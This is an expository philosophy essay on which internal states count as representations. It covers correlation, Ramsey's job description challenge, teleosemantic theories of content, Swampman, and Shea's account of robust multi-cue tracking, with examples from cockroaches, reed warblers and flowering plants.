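# Which Internal States Count as Representations: Stabilisation, Robustness and the Problem of Over-Attribution

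## What is the difference between carrying information and representing?

In the sciences of the mind, a representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, usually something outside it. Psychologists explain how someone crosses a busy street by describing what their brain represents about the traffic. Neuroscientists report that groups of cells represent faces, places or directions of motion. AI researchers study the representations that a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections, acquires in training. These fields all rely heavily on the word, but Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, an overview of a recent collection of papers on the subject, reports "a marked lack of agreement about what that term means".

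Heart rate rises with excitement, so a doctor watching a pulse monitor can learn something about a patient's mood. Few people would say that the heart represents excitement, but when a neuroscientist finds a brain cell that fires faster whenever a face appears, it is normal to say that the cell represents faces. Both are internal states. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses this term for any measured condition inside a system, whether or not it represents anything. Heart rate and the cell's firing both vary with something else, so if only one of them is a representation, something other than that variation must make the difference.

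The vehicle of a representation is the physical state or structure that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a rat whose hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, contains cells that fire in different patterns at different places. The firing pattern is the vehicle, and its content is that the rat is at a certain spot. If the pattern for one corner occurs while the rat is in another, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. This is misrepresentation, in which the vehicle occurs but its content is incorrect. Psychologists explain a lot of failed behaviour this way, just as they explain successful behaviour by correct representation.

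The food in this example is distal, meaning that it lies in the world beyond the rat's inputs and outputs. The rat's body can react directly only to cues, such as the light that reaches its eyes or the odour that reaches its nose. Representation is interesting in large part because the rat nevertheless manages to deal with distal things such as food, walls and predators.

### Why correlation is not enough

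The obvious first proposal is that a state represents whatever it correlates with. Shea defines correlational information as follows. An item *a* being in state F carries correlational information about an item *b* being in state G if and only if

P(G*b* | F*a*) ≠ P(G*b*).

In words, the probability that *b* is in state G is different given that *a* is in state F than it is otherwise. Smoke at the windows raises the probability of a fire in the house, and forty-two rings in a tree trunk raise the probability that the tree is forty-two years old. For the heart example, suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person has a 0.1 probability of being excited overall and a 0.4 probability when their pulse is fast. A fast pulse then raises the probability of excitement, so it carries information about excitement.

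Correlational information is useful because an animal that cannot observe a predator directly can respond to something that correlates with predators. But correlation is far too weak to define representation.

One reason is that correlation is very common. Green leaves carry information about past sunlight, and a broken window carries information about the stone that broke it. Another is that correlation is symmetric. The inequality P(G | F) > P(G) holds exactly when P(F and G) > P(F) × P(G), and swapping F and G doesn't change the second inequality. With the numbers above, excitement raises the probability of a fast pulse from 0.2 to 0.8. So if correlation were enough for the pulse to represent excitement, excitement would also represent the pulse, and every cause would represent its effects. But A can represent B without B representing A, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science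 lists among the widely accepted constraints on any theory of representation.

Correlation also fails to single out one content. Baker and colleagues discuss simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. These cells respond to a bright patch next to a dark one at a certain angle. Such a cell correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small element of visual texture, and on the correlational proposal it represents all of them at once. Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't solve the problem because, as Shea points out, a brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states just before and after it, so nobody would represent food or faces. The strongest correlation is also not always the one that matters. An animal may rely on a state that only slightly raises the probability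 of a predator, because missing a predator is fatal.

The failure that has troubled philosophers most is that correlation leaves no room for error. In the invented example, the pulse is fast without excitement six times in ten, but nothing in the probabilities marks those occasions as mistakes. A fast pulse also correlates with climbing stairs, with fever, and with the disjunction "excited, or climbing stairs, or feverish". If the list is long enough, a fast pulse never counts as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In Shea's version, someone takes an odd-looking fox for a dog. If the content of the person's state is "a dog or a brown, furry object", the person has made no error.

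Baker and colleagues add the case of two people, one who sees normally and one who wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The second person reaches left for objects on the right, at least at first, and the natural explanation is that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet both visual systems carry the same amount of information about the scene, since flipping an image loses none. Explaining why the two people behave differently therefore requires more than measuring how much information their visual systems carry.

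### Two questions and a job description

Correlation may still be an ingredient of representation, as Shea thinks. What else is needed depends on which question we are trying to answer, and the philosopher William Ramsey has argued that there are two. The first, which he asks in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), is what makes a physical state function as a representation. The second is what gives a representation its particular content. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (2016), Ramsey complains that philosophers and cognitive scientists tend to confuse the two questions or ignore the first.

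*Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) gives an example that shows why the question about function needs its own answer. Suppose a physiologist claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood, and explains how by describing the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that regulate them. This is a good account of filtering, but nothing in it seems to be a representation. We could easily assign a content to the level of one of those hormones, since it varies with how concentrated the blood is, but that content would not help explain how kidneys filter blood.

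Not everyone accepts the separation. Shea offers a single account meant to settle both whether a state represents and what it represents. This seems reasonable as long as the conditions for having content are demanding. If they are lax, the account will count states as representations that nobody had reason to call representations. Morgan, following Ramsey, makes this complaint about one version of teleosemantics, the family of theories that tie content to biological function. That version implies that a flow of adrenaline represents situations calling for strenuous activity.

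Ramsey's job description challenge requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain, in causal or computational terms, how the system uses it as one. Ramsey bases the job description on ordinary representations such as maps, words and beliefs, and Morgan identifies three marks of these. A representation is about something, it can misrepresent, and its content is relevant to what it causes. For example, representing a person as a friend leads to a greeting, while representing the same person as an enemy leads to a less friendly response. Maps and words have these marks because people read them. The brain contains no reader, and positing one would only raise the same question about the reader's own states, so the explanation has to be mechanical throughout.

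The challenge grew out of Ramsey's experience as a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing early neural networks. Ramsey kept asking exactly how the networks' nodes and connections functioned as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

Ramsey argues that many of the states scientists call representations could be working as receptors. A receptor is a state that a particular condition reliably sets off, and that has no further role that would make it a representation. Scientists often call a state a representation only because something reliably sets it off. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists some of Ramsey's examples: edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the prey-detecting mechanism of the Venus flytrap. Ramsey compares these with things that work in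 the same way but that nobody is tempted to call representations. Antibodies respond to infections, and the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap turns the water on when hands come near, doing the job of the handle on an ordinary tap. Saying that the tap "recognises" hands adds nothing to an account of how it works. Ramsey calls such states "relay circuits or causal mediators".

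A system can exploit a correlation without the correlated state representing anything. A gardener might plant a tree where its shadow will cover a bench in the afternoon. The gardener exploits the shadow's reliable dependence on the sun's position to stay cool, but the shadow need not represent anything. The case would be different if the gardener used the shadow to tell the time.

Morgan argues that this proves less than Ramsey wants. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help the flies avoid extreme heat. The fly uses them to stay cool, like the gardener under the tree, but they may also inform the fly about where the heat is coming from. Ramsey's cases show only that a state does not represent merely because something reliably triggers it and the system exploits that fact. The state might still represent because of some other feature. This objection looks right, but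 the challenge remains, because anyone who credits the fly's neurons with content has to say what that feature is. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) extends the challenge to states that direct action. Ward also notes a more basic disagreement, since some philosophers doubt that a scientific term has to match the ordinary notion of a map or a sign at all.

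Ramsey also says that a test for representation must not be so weak that representation turns up everywhere, nor so strong that it excludes states that scientists have good reason to treat as representations. Ward calls this the Goldilocks Constraint. Correlation is too weak a test. Requiring a conscious reader would be too strong, since no state of the visual cortex would pass. Requiring the represented thing to be present would also be too strong, since people can imagine what is not there. Ramsey worries far more about tests that are too weak. On the receptor notion, the claim that thinking involves representations means only that it involves states that specific conditions trigger, which Ramsey calls a "remarkably boring thesis". Ramsey prefers to count states as representations when they serve as parts of an internal model.

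### Three uses of one word

Researchers disagree partly because they use the word "representation" for different things. Baker and colleagues sort these uses into three levels. The fusiform face area, a patch of the human brain that responds strongly to faces, can illustrate all three.

At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information. Activity in the face area counts because it depends statistically on whether a face is in view. Heart rate would count by the same standard. Machine-learning researchers often use the word this way when they call the activity in any layer of a network a representation of the network's input.

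Level 2 adds that the information must be usable, meaning that it bears on the system's goals, comes in a format that other parts of the system could readily use, or both. The texture of a maze's walls is no use to a rat looking for the way through, but it becomes useful if the rat might climb out. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but in a form that the brain must process much further before it can act on it. The usual test is whether a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the measured activity, can learn to recover the information. Such decoders can tell from brain scans of the face area whether a person is looking at a face. Level 2 also allows for error. If the area's task is to find other people, its response to an electric socket that looks like a face counts as a misrepresentation, not as a correct report of "a face or a socket".

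Level 3 requires the system to use the information, so that the state affects what happens downstream. A decoder shows only that somebody could use it. Evidence that the system does use it comes from intervention. Electrical stimulation of the face area makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition while leaving other visual abilities intact.

Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are tools for different purposes and that a higher one is not more correct. One drawback of Level 3 is that it excludes a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and will only later learn to understand. They also asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 computational neuroscience conference at which level they thought about representation and at which they published. The answers varied, and some people thought at a higher level than they published, but nobody reported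 the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but the pattern fits a familiar habit among readers of taking a study that demonstrates a correlation to show that the brain uses the information.

The job description challenge remains open even at Level 3. The sensor in the automatic tap carries information about hands in a format that the valve can use, and the valve uses it. If that is all representing takes, the tap represents hands. Baker and colleagues recognise this difficulty. A stroke can change how a frog catches prey, and so can stimulating just the neurons that produce a hallucinated worm. Only the stimulation changes the behaviour through representational content, and they write that this difference "involves more than the bare fact of causal mediation".

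The worry behind this debate is over-attribution, which is crediting a system with representations that it does not have or whose attribution explains nothing. Nearly every organ and device contains states that respond to some condition and help to bring about a useful result, because it evolved or was designed that way. If all these states represent, then to say that a brain or a neural network represents is to say little more than that it evolved or was designed, which does not explain how it does anything. A property can be everywhere and still be explanatory, as mass is, because differences in mass affect what things do. But in the cases Ramsey collects, one can delete the talk of content and lose nothing. Sprevak and Fallon report that Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer now press the same point against recent attempts to test for representations in the brain, arguing that explanations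 in terms of causal mediators do just as well.

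## What does a history of selection, learning or design add?

The fast pulse in the earlier example could never be a mistake because correlation, unlike function, sets no standard for it to fall short of. A heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, which is why doctors regard the heart as defective. An item can also have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilising eggs is still their function.

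Defenders of teleosemantics, which ties content to biological function, explain misrepresentation along the same lines. Roughly, a state misrepresents when it occurs in circumstances where it cannot do what it is there to do. The theory is meant to explain minds, so the phrase "there to do" must not presuppose a mind with purposes. Most defenders therefore explain a thing's function by its history. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping by earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce, which is part of why animals have hearts today.

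### From function to content

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from indication, a very strict kind of correlation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state R indicates a condition C if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is one. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. It would no longer indicate a visitor if people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them.

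R cannot indicate C when C is absent, so a state cannot indicate something falsely. Dretske proposed that R represents C if selection or learning gave R its role in causing some movement because R indicated C. R then has the function of indicating C, and keeps that function when it later occurs without C. Its content therefore depends on what it indicated while it was acquiring its role. This requires R to be perfectly reliable throughout that period, and Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, doubted that real states often are.

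The philosopher Ruth Millikan stresses in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that devices cannot always perform their functions, and on her theory a representation can be wrong most of the time. To determine what a state represents, she looks at its consumers, the systems that respond to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped beavers in the past only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger, however often beavers splash when there is none.

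The consumer can also be part of the same animal. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Doing so fed ancestral frogs only when the object was food, so on Millikan's account the state that triggers the tongue represents food. A frog that snaps at a speck of dirt misrepresents it as food, even though the frog's eyes and brain are working normally. On this account, content depends on what had to be true for the consumers' responses to succeed in the cases that explain why those consumers exist today.

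Paul Pietroski's invented case of the kimu shows how much this choice matters. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger, and a liking for that state. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this escape. On a theory based on what triggers the state, it could represent red, but on Millikan's theory it represents the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds Millikan's result hard to believe, because a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

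Papineau, whose theory resembles Millikan's, replies that we tend to imagine the kimu with general-purpose colour vision, which might help them find apples or avoid blood. A state with that many uses might well represent red. If the state only ever sends kimu uphill, reading it as "no snorf here" is less strange. The reply is fair, but it makes content depend on how many uses a state has as well as on why it evolved.

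### Wright's definition and what it lets in

Both theories need an account of functions, and most philosophers in this tradition build on an article that Larry Wright published in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, wrote that much of the later literature amounts to refining Wright's original idea. As Shea presents the definition, a thing S has the function of doing F if and only if two conditions hold:

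(a) F results from the presence of S; and

(b) S is present because it does F.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and pumping blood is a consequence of their being there. The definition removes an old puzzle about how a good effect could explain the thing that produces it, since past pumping, rather than today's, explains today's heart. The same reasoning covers a habit that someone keeps because it has been useful before.

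Wright's definition assigns functions to too many things, since many things are there because of what they do. Suppose a small rock on a river bed holds a larger rock in place above it, and would wash away if it did not. Holding up the larger rock is a consequence of the small rock's being there, and the small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, so by Wright's definition that is its function. Or suppose a hose leaks gas that poisons everyone who comes close enough to repair it. The hose goes on leaking because it poisons people, so by the same definition poisoning them is its function. The complaint that the definition is too broad goes back at least to Christopher Boorse's *Wright on functions* (1976).

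Wright later accepted the complaint in another case. Suppose a man grips a pole, and electricity runs through him and stops him from letting go. The definition implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright responded in 2010 by requiring the consequence to be a "virtue", which for evolved traits means that it is adaptive.

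Condition (a) is also a problem, because pumping is not a consequence of a heart that cannot pump, so it is unclear how such a heart could have the function of pumping. Functions were attractive in the first place because they allowed for such failures. Many of Wright's successors drop (a) and replace the general "because" in (b) with selection.

### Three ways to stabilise an outcome

Shea expects any single formula as general as Wright's to let in too much, and offers a list instead. An output F of a system S, which can be a movement or one of its effects on the world, is a stabilised function of S if and only if at least one of these processes has systematically stabilised S's production of F:

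- natural selection, where producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- learning with feedback, where producing F contributed to S's disposition to produce it;
- persistence, where S is an organism and producing F contributed directly to keeping it alive.

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction, which often takes it somewhere safer. Earlier tumbles helped keep the bacterium alive to tumble now, so getting away from harmful chemicals is one of its stabilised functions. Shea's example of learning is a volunteer who earns points, exchangeable for money, by pressing one key for one picture and a different key for another. The payments explain why the volunteer now has this habit, even if we don't know why money rewards people.

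Natural selection, learning and the organism's own survival usually favour the same outcome. A mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden repeats a behaviour that has fed it, that it has learned, and that natural selection favoured in its ancestors. But the three processes can conflict. Selection can stabilise mating in some male spiders even though the female will then eat them. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a function that helps neither its survival nor its reproduction.

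The word "directly" keeps the list of functions short. When a macaque moves its arm and gets a grape, both help explain why it will reach again, but only getting the grape does so directly. "Systematically" excludes flukes, in which a behaviour happens to do some good once for no general reason.

The rock and the hose are excluded because neither is an organism. This may look ad hoc, especially as Shea takes the category of organism from biology without defining it. Shea argues that these three processes are the ones that, in nature, tend to accompany outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions. This argument is weakest for persistence. Selection and learning favour one output over its alternatives, whereas staying alive, as Shea acknowledges, makes everything the organism does more likely. Shea replies that staying alive also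 gives an animal time to learn, which makes its behaviour more robust.

Engineers can give a system a function without any such history. Shea imagines a robot that finds its way to a power source from many starting points and then uses the energy to blow itself up. Feedback would never stabilise reaching the power source, yet that is plainly the robot's task. Shea therefore counts an outcome as a task function if the system produces it robustly and it is either a stabilised function or something a designer intended. A neural network has designers and a training history that might count as stabilisation. But design cannot explain where representation originally comes from, because designers' intentions depend on the content of their own mental states.

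### Catcher and Misser

Many philosophers would prefer not to appeal to history, because an animal's present structure seems to explain what it does without any reference to its ancestry. Shea responds with two imaginary systems that have come together by chance and so have no past. Catcher reaches for moving objects and catches them, correcting its reach if the object changes course. Misser reaches slightly to the outside of the object's path, so that the object glances off the edge of its hand, and it is just as consistent and also corrects for disturbances. If a system's functions are whatever it is now robustly disposed to do, then Misser fails when it occasionally catches an object, just as Catcher fails when it occasionally misses one.

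Suppose that a chance event alters Catcher's insides so that it behaves exactly like Misser, and an object bounces off its hand. Either it has misrepresented the object's path or it has succeeded at a new task. If its current dispositions determine its task, it has succeeded, because they are the same as Misser's. But this view implies that no system could ever go wrong consistently, and we want to say that a guided missile is in error even if it lands a kilometre north of its target every time because it misrepresents its own position. Appealing to history gives the right result, because if earlier catches fed Catcher or trained its reach, then catching is its function and the altered Catcher is failing.

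The example is effective against anyone who identifies functions with current dispositions, but less so against someone who identifies them with current benefits. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. If Catcher and Misser were animals that lived on what they caught, Nanay could say that Misser fails from the start.

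Shea has two other objections to such forward-looking accounts. Almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some circumstances, so an organism would have far too many functions. And a behaviour's possible future benefits cannot explain why it occurs now.

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, raises a related problem for Nanay's theory of the representations that directly guide action. On this theory, such a state has content only if carrying information would contribute to the animal's fitness, and the problem is which circumstances are relevant. If they are the animal's actual circumstances, then an animal in a sheltered breeding programme, where nothing it does affects its fitness, has no such representations, although it clearly still acts. If they are standard circumstances, with a healthy body and a suitable environment, then something has to determine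 what is standard. Hundertmark argues that this is most plausibly the way selection designed the animal, which brings history back in. Hundertmark allows that a theory about types of trait, rather than individual traits, might escape the dilemma, though it would face other difficulties.

This seems to me a better reason for wanting history than Catcher and Misser alone.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to requiring a history for representation comes from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being, called Swampman, who walks and talks like anyone else. Swampman has no history and therefore no historical functions, so on teleosemantic theories it represents nothing, which seems wrong to most people.

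Millikan's answer, as Shea reports it, is that humans belong to a historical kind, the species *Homo sapiens*, and swampman does not, so what we know about humans would apply to swampman only by accident. Shea objects that some of what we know about humans, such as how fast they fall from a cliff, applies to swampman without any accident. Millikan needs to explain why content should depend on ancestry when how fast something falls does not.

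Papineau compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H2O. We can imagine a clear, tasteless liquid with some other chemical composition, but that doesn't show that water isn't H2O, because chemists were investigating the water that actually exists. He argues that every actual system that represents has a history of selection, so an imaginary exception is not a counterexample. He accepts that if a swampman really existed, teleosemantics would be false.

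Peter Schulte replied that the composition of water explains why it behaves as it does, whereas the ancestry of a brain state does not explain what the state does now. Its present structure explains that, and swampman has the same structure. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, answered that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together across its members. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies share acute senses, an ability to swoop and large beaks or mouths because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. Representational systems also evolved many times, and common selective pressures explain why they share a set of features, such as recognising the same thing from different angles and improving through learning.

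This answers Schulte's objection, but an opponent can accept the explanation and still regard selection as the cause of representation, not as part of what representation is. Papineau replies in his earlier chapter that someone could insist a watch need not have a designer as long as it keeps time, but would gain nothing by doing so, since every actual watch has one. This is a sensible reason to adopt a historical concept of representation, but a much weaker reason to think that swampman would represent nothing.

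Shea accepts that a swamp system starts without content, and tries to make this easier to believe with an example of two swamp macaques. One grasps the grapes it sees, while the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, there is no real sense in which either is getting it right. But grasping grapes soon feeds the first macaque and reinforces its way of reaching, while nothing comparable supports the other's habit. Grasping grapes then becomes a stabilised function, and misses count as errors. If evolution were the only source of functions, a swamp creature would represent nothing even after a long life of learning.

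Shea also limits the theory to fairly simple systems that operate below conscious thought, and allows that a swamp human's conscious thoughts might have content from the beginning. This makes the theory easier to accept, partly because it no longer applies to the case where the intuition against it is strongest.

### Hearts and roots

Having a function is not enough to make something a representation. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, and roots of taking up water. Both can fail, but a root that grows into dry soil isn't mistaken about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleological theories mainly concern what gives a state its content, not what makes it a representation.

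Even robustness and a history of selection together do not show that a process involves representations. Shea gives the example of sex determination, the process by which an embryo develops as male or female. Natural selection has given it various backup mechanisms, so that the traits an animal needs to be male, for instance, reliably develop together. The outcome is both stabilised and robust, but Shea sees no need for representations to explain how it comes about.

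## Why should it matter whether a state responds to one cue or several?

The backup mechanisms in sex determination keep an embryo's own development on course, but an animal looking for food or avoiding predators has to deal with distal things through cues, and it may rely on one cue or combine several. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a popular strategy of distinguishing representations from mere causal mediators by requiring that a representation not depend on one specific stimulus. It lists Shea and the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny among those who use this strategy.

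### Detection and robust tracking

Sterelny's version comes from his book on the evolution of cognition, *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, explains that Sterelny's detection systems each link one specific cue to one specific response. Sterelny's example is the cockroach, which runs away from a gust of air.

Camhi, Tom and Volman (1978), in *The Escape Behavior of the Cockroach Periplaneta americana*, showed that cockroaches rely largely on the gust from a toad's strike to escape it. Cockroaches have wind-sensitive hairs on their cerci, two appendages at the rear of the abdomen. In a chamber with a hungry toad, normal cockroaches escaped 24 of 44 strikes. Those with wax over their cerci escaped only 2 of 24, while those with wax elsewhere on the abdomen escaped 17 of 36. Without wind, the sight, sound, smell and vibrations of a toad did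 not make cockroaches flee. The toad's lunge moves the air at only about two centimetres per second when the cockroach has to react, but even weaker puffs set off escape movements in restrained cockroaches.

A system that responds to a single cue takes few resources to build and run. Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind* gives the example of ants that remove dead nestmates when they detect oleic acid, which decaying ants give off. This works well as long as oleic acid reliably indicates a corpse. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when simple cues reliably indicate the things that matter to an animal. In a translucent environment, cues are less reliable, because one important thing may go with many different cues, or very different things may produce the same cue. An environment is hostile when other organisms cause the confusion because they benefit from it. Some predators copy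 the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that approach. Some parasitic beetles copy the chemical signals of ants, and the ants feed them.

Sterelny argues that selection in such environments can favour robust tracking, in which an animal responds to several cues together, when the benefits of better discrimination outweigh its drawbacks. The standard example is the reed warbler, a marsh bird whose nests cuckoos parasitise. The cuckoo's egg often resembles the warbler's, and the cuckoo chick throws everything else out of the nest. But a warbler that rejects one of its own eggs by mistake loses one of its young. According to Spurrett, Sterelny's list of warblers' cues includes the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest.

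Thorogood and Davies (2016), in *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, tested how warblers combine cues of this kind. They placed a model cuckoo or a harmless model parrot at a pair's nest, and another model on a neighbour's territory, where they played recorded alarm calls to attract the pair. They then painted spots on one of the pair's eggs. Of 82 pairs, 14 rejected an egg, and rejection was more common only among pairs that had seen a model cuckoo in both places. In a second experiment, with 32 pairs, two sightings at the pair's own nest had less effect than one there and one next door, which ruled out the possibility that any two sightings were enough.

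Each cue is unreliable alone. Cuckoos look like hawks, so a warbler may be unsure what it has seen, and a cuckoo sometimes visits a nest without laying. A cuckoo at a neighbouring nest shows that one is active in the area, but it will not lay in every nest there. Cuckoos had parasitised only about 5% of the nests in the study area, which makes a single cue even less reliable. In an invented example, a cue occurs at 80% of parasitised nests and 20% of others. If 5% of nests are parasitised, a nest with this cue has only a 17% chance of containing a cuckoo's egg, so a warbler that acted on one cue would usually be wrong. The chance rises to 46% with two such cues and 77% with three, provided that the cues err independently.

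### What makes an outcome robust

Robust tracking describes how an animal registers something. Shea's notion of a robust outcome function, one of the ingredients of a task function, concerns what the whole system brings about. An output F of a system S is a robust outcome function if and only if:

(i) S produces F in response to a range of different inputs; and

(ii) F comes about in a range of different relevant external conditions.

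Reaching for an object meets both conditions. People can reach for objects they see in many positions, and if an experimenter secretly moves the target during a rapid eye movement, the hand changes course and still reaches it. Shea deliberately leaves goals out of the definition, because a test for representation would be circular if it assumed that the system already represented its goal.

External conditions are relevant if they affect whether the system succeeds. Wind matters to a squirrel balancing on its way to a bird feeder, for example, but the alignment of the planets usually doesn't affect success.

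Some philosophers would also require the system to use different means in different circumstances, as the hand does when it changes course. Shea rejects this because natural selection often produces a single strategy that covers every case. A plant whose seeds need a gap in the forest can scatter them in all directions, regardless of where the nearest gap is. It still has to scatter them in the right season, and selection will typically make it use several cues to get the timing right.

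A ball that constantly shakes itself would also reach the bottom of a rough, shallow crater from many starting points. This is robust in an everyday sense, but the ball fails condition (i) because it shakes in the same way whatever happens to it, so it isn't adapting its behaviour to its circumstances. The seed-scattering plant differs from the ball only in when it acts, but Shea thinks that difference is enough to meet the condition.

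Condition (i) depends on how we count inputs. Two inputs do not count as different if the system cannot detect the difference, or if a single mechanism responds to both simply because of how it works. If a temperature of 20°C sets off an internal state, then 19.5°C and 20.5°C will probably set it off too, and Shea treats all three as one input. If an increase in light also sets off the state, that is a second input.

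The rule is sensible, but it replaces the problem of counting inputs with the problem of counting mechanisms. *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a study of a related warbler, lists size and shape among both the cues a bird might get by touch and those it might get by sight. Under Shea's rule, felt size and seen size seem to be two inputs, because they reach the bird through different senses. It is less clear how many inputs a plant gets from three separate but identical thermometers, since they are three devices that all respond to the same kind of thing.

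It makes sense to count the three thermometers as one input because a cold afternoon would make them all misleading at once, so the plant would gain little from having more than one. Light and temperature are more useful together because conditions that make one misleading may not affect the other. Shea does not state the rule in terms of independent errors, but doing so explains why temperature and light should count as two inputs when two temperature readings taken near each other do not.

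### From the rifle to the flower

To explain why this matters for representation, Shea starts with a rifle, an example from Ramsey. The user's finger pulls the trigger, which releases the firing pin, which ignites the charge and sends off the bullet. Some theories of content imply that the pin's movement represents that the finger has pulled back and instructs the cartridge to fire. But describing the pin this way adds nothing to the mechanical account, because each step in the representational story matches exactly one step in the causal story, with the same connections between them.

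Shea argues that a state several cues can produce differs from a state that responds to only one. The causal explanation then has a separate chain for each cue, whereas the representational explanation has a single link between the state and a distal condition. Shea calls this bridging. For example, a monkey can learn to choose the larger of two collections of objects, and activity in part of its brain correlates with the number of objects, even though the sights and sounds that convey the number vary greatly and no single pattern of light or sound corresponds to there being, say, six objects.

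Bridging can also occur on the output side. If we watched only the thumbs of a teenager playing a phone game, they would seem to move at random. The movements make sense once we see the screen, because many different combinations have the same effect on the game's character. Similarly, the monkey uses different arm movements to reach the same collection from different positions.

Shea's simplest example of bridging is a plant that opens its flowers by day and closes them in the evening. Closing is not a robust outcome if the plant responds only to temperature. If it also responds to light, it has two ways of detecting the evening, and Shea counts closing in the evening as a very simple task function.

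A version with three cues shows the pattern in numbers. Suppose that dim light, cool air and damp air each indicate evening to the plant, and that an internal state closes the flower whenever at least two of them occur. Assume that:

- the plant is equally likely to face evening or day on any given occasion;
- each cue is right 80% of the time, both in the evening and by day; and
- given the time of day, the cues err independently of one another.

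All three cues are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The state therefore matches the time of day with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The state matches each cue less often. When the light cue is right, the state agrees with it unless the other two are both wrong, so they agree with probability 0.96. When the light cue is wrong, the state agrees with it unless the other two are both right, so they agree with probability 0.36. Overall, the state matches the light cue with probability 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84, and the same is true for each of the other two cues.

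A state that depends on the light cue alone matches that cue 100% of the time but evening only 80% of the time. The three-cue state is more closely connected with evening than with any of its cues. Someone who studied the three-cue plant one cue at a time would find three imperfect connections and miss the stronger one with evening.

The three-cue plant also keeps working when one cue fails, an advantage Browne stresses. If the light sensor breaks and always signals day, the flower still matches the time of day 80% of the time, the same rate as a one-cue plant whose sensor works normally. If another organism could make the light cue wrong every time, the three-cue plant would still be right 64% of the time, while a plant that relied only on light would always be wrong.

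These results depend heavily on the third assumption. A storm can make the air dark, cool and damp at once. In the extreme case where the three cues always err together, the state matches evening 80% of the time and each cue 100% of the time, just like the one-cue state. Having three kinds of sensor is therefore not enough to produce this pattern, because evening must also be the main thing the cues have in common.

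### One complicated cue?

One could object that the three-cue plant really has a single, complicated cue. Four of the eight possible combinations of the three cues close the flower. If we define a complex cue as any of those four combinations, the state matches it 100% of the time but matches evening only 89.6% of the time. Describing the state as a representation then seems to relabel a causal chain after all, with the complex cue as the trigger.

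One reply, suggested by Shea's discussion of bridging, is that a purely causal account can include all four combinations only as a list, so it misses the distal pattern that unites them. Naming the list doesn't explain why anything belongs on it. Temperatures of 19.5°C and 20.5°C belong together because they are physically similar. Dim light and damp air aren't physically similar, but they are useful to the plant as a set because both tend to occur in the evening.

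The objector might answer that evening also explains why a one-cue plant responds to temperature, since closing at the wrong time would not have helped its ancestors. This is true, so a history of selection cannot by itself distinguish the two plants. But in the three-cue plant, evening explains both why the plant closes at certain times and why such different conditions have the same effect. This seems to be the best reply to the objection, although it makes the test depend on what unifies a group of causes, which is harder to settle than the number of sensors.

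The reply is much weaker for a plant that closes only when conditions are both dim and cool. Such a plant uses two cues, but only their combination produces the response, so "dim and cool" looks a lot like a single cue. The plant may not even meet condition (i), because in Shea's example either temperature or light alone sets off the state. As Browne describes it, though, robust tracking includes cases where an animal wants more evidence before acting. The reed warblers that rejected an egg only after meeting a cuckoo in both places seem to be such a case. Shea's definition doesn't specify whether a rule that requires every cue counts as a response to different inputs or to one.

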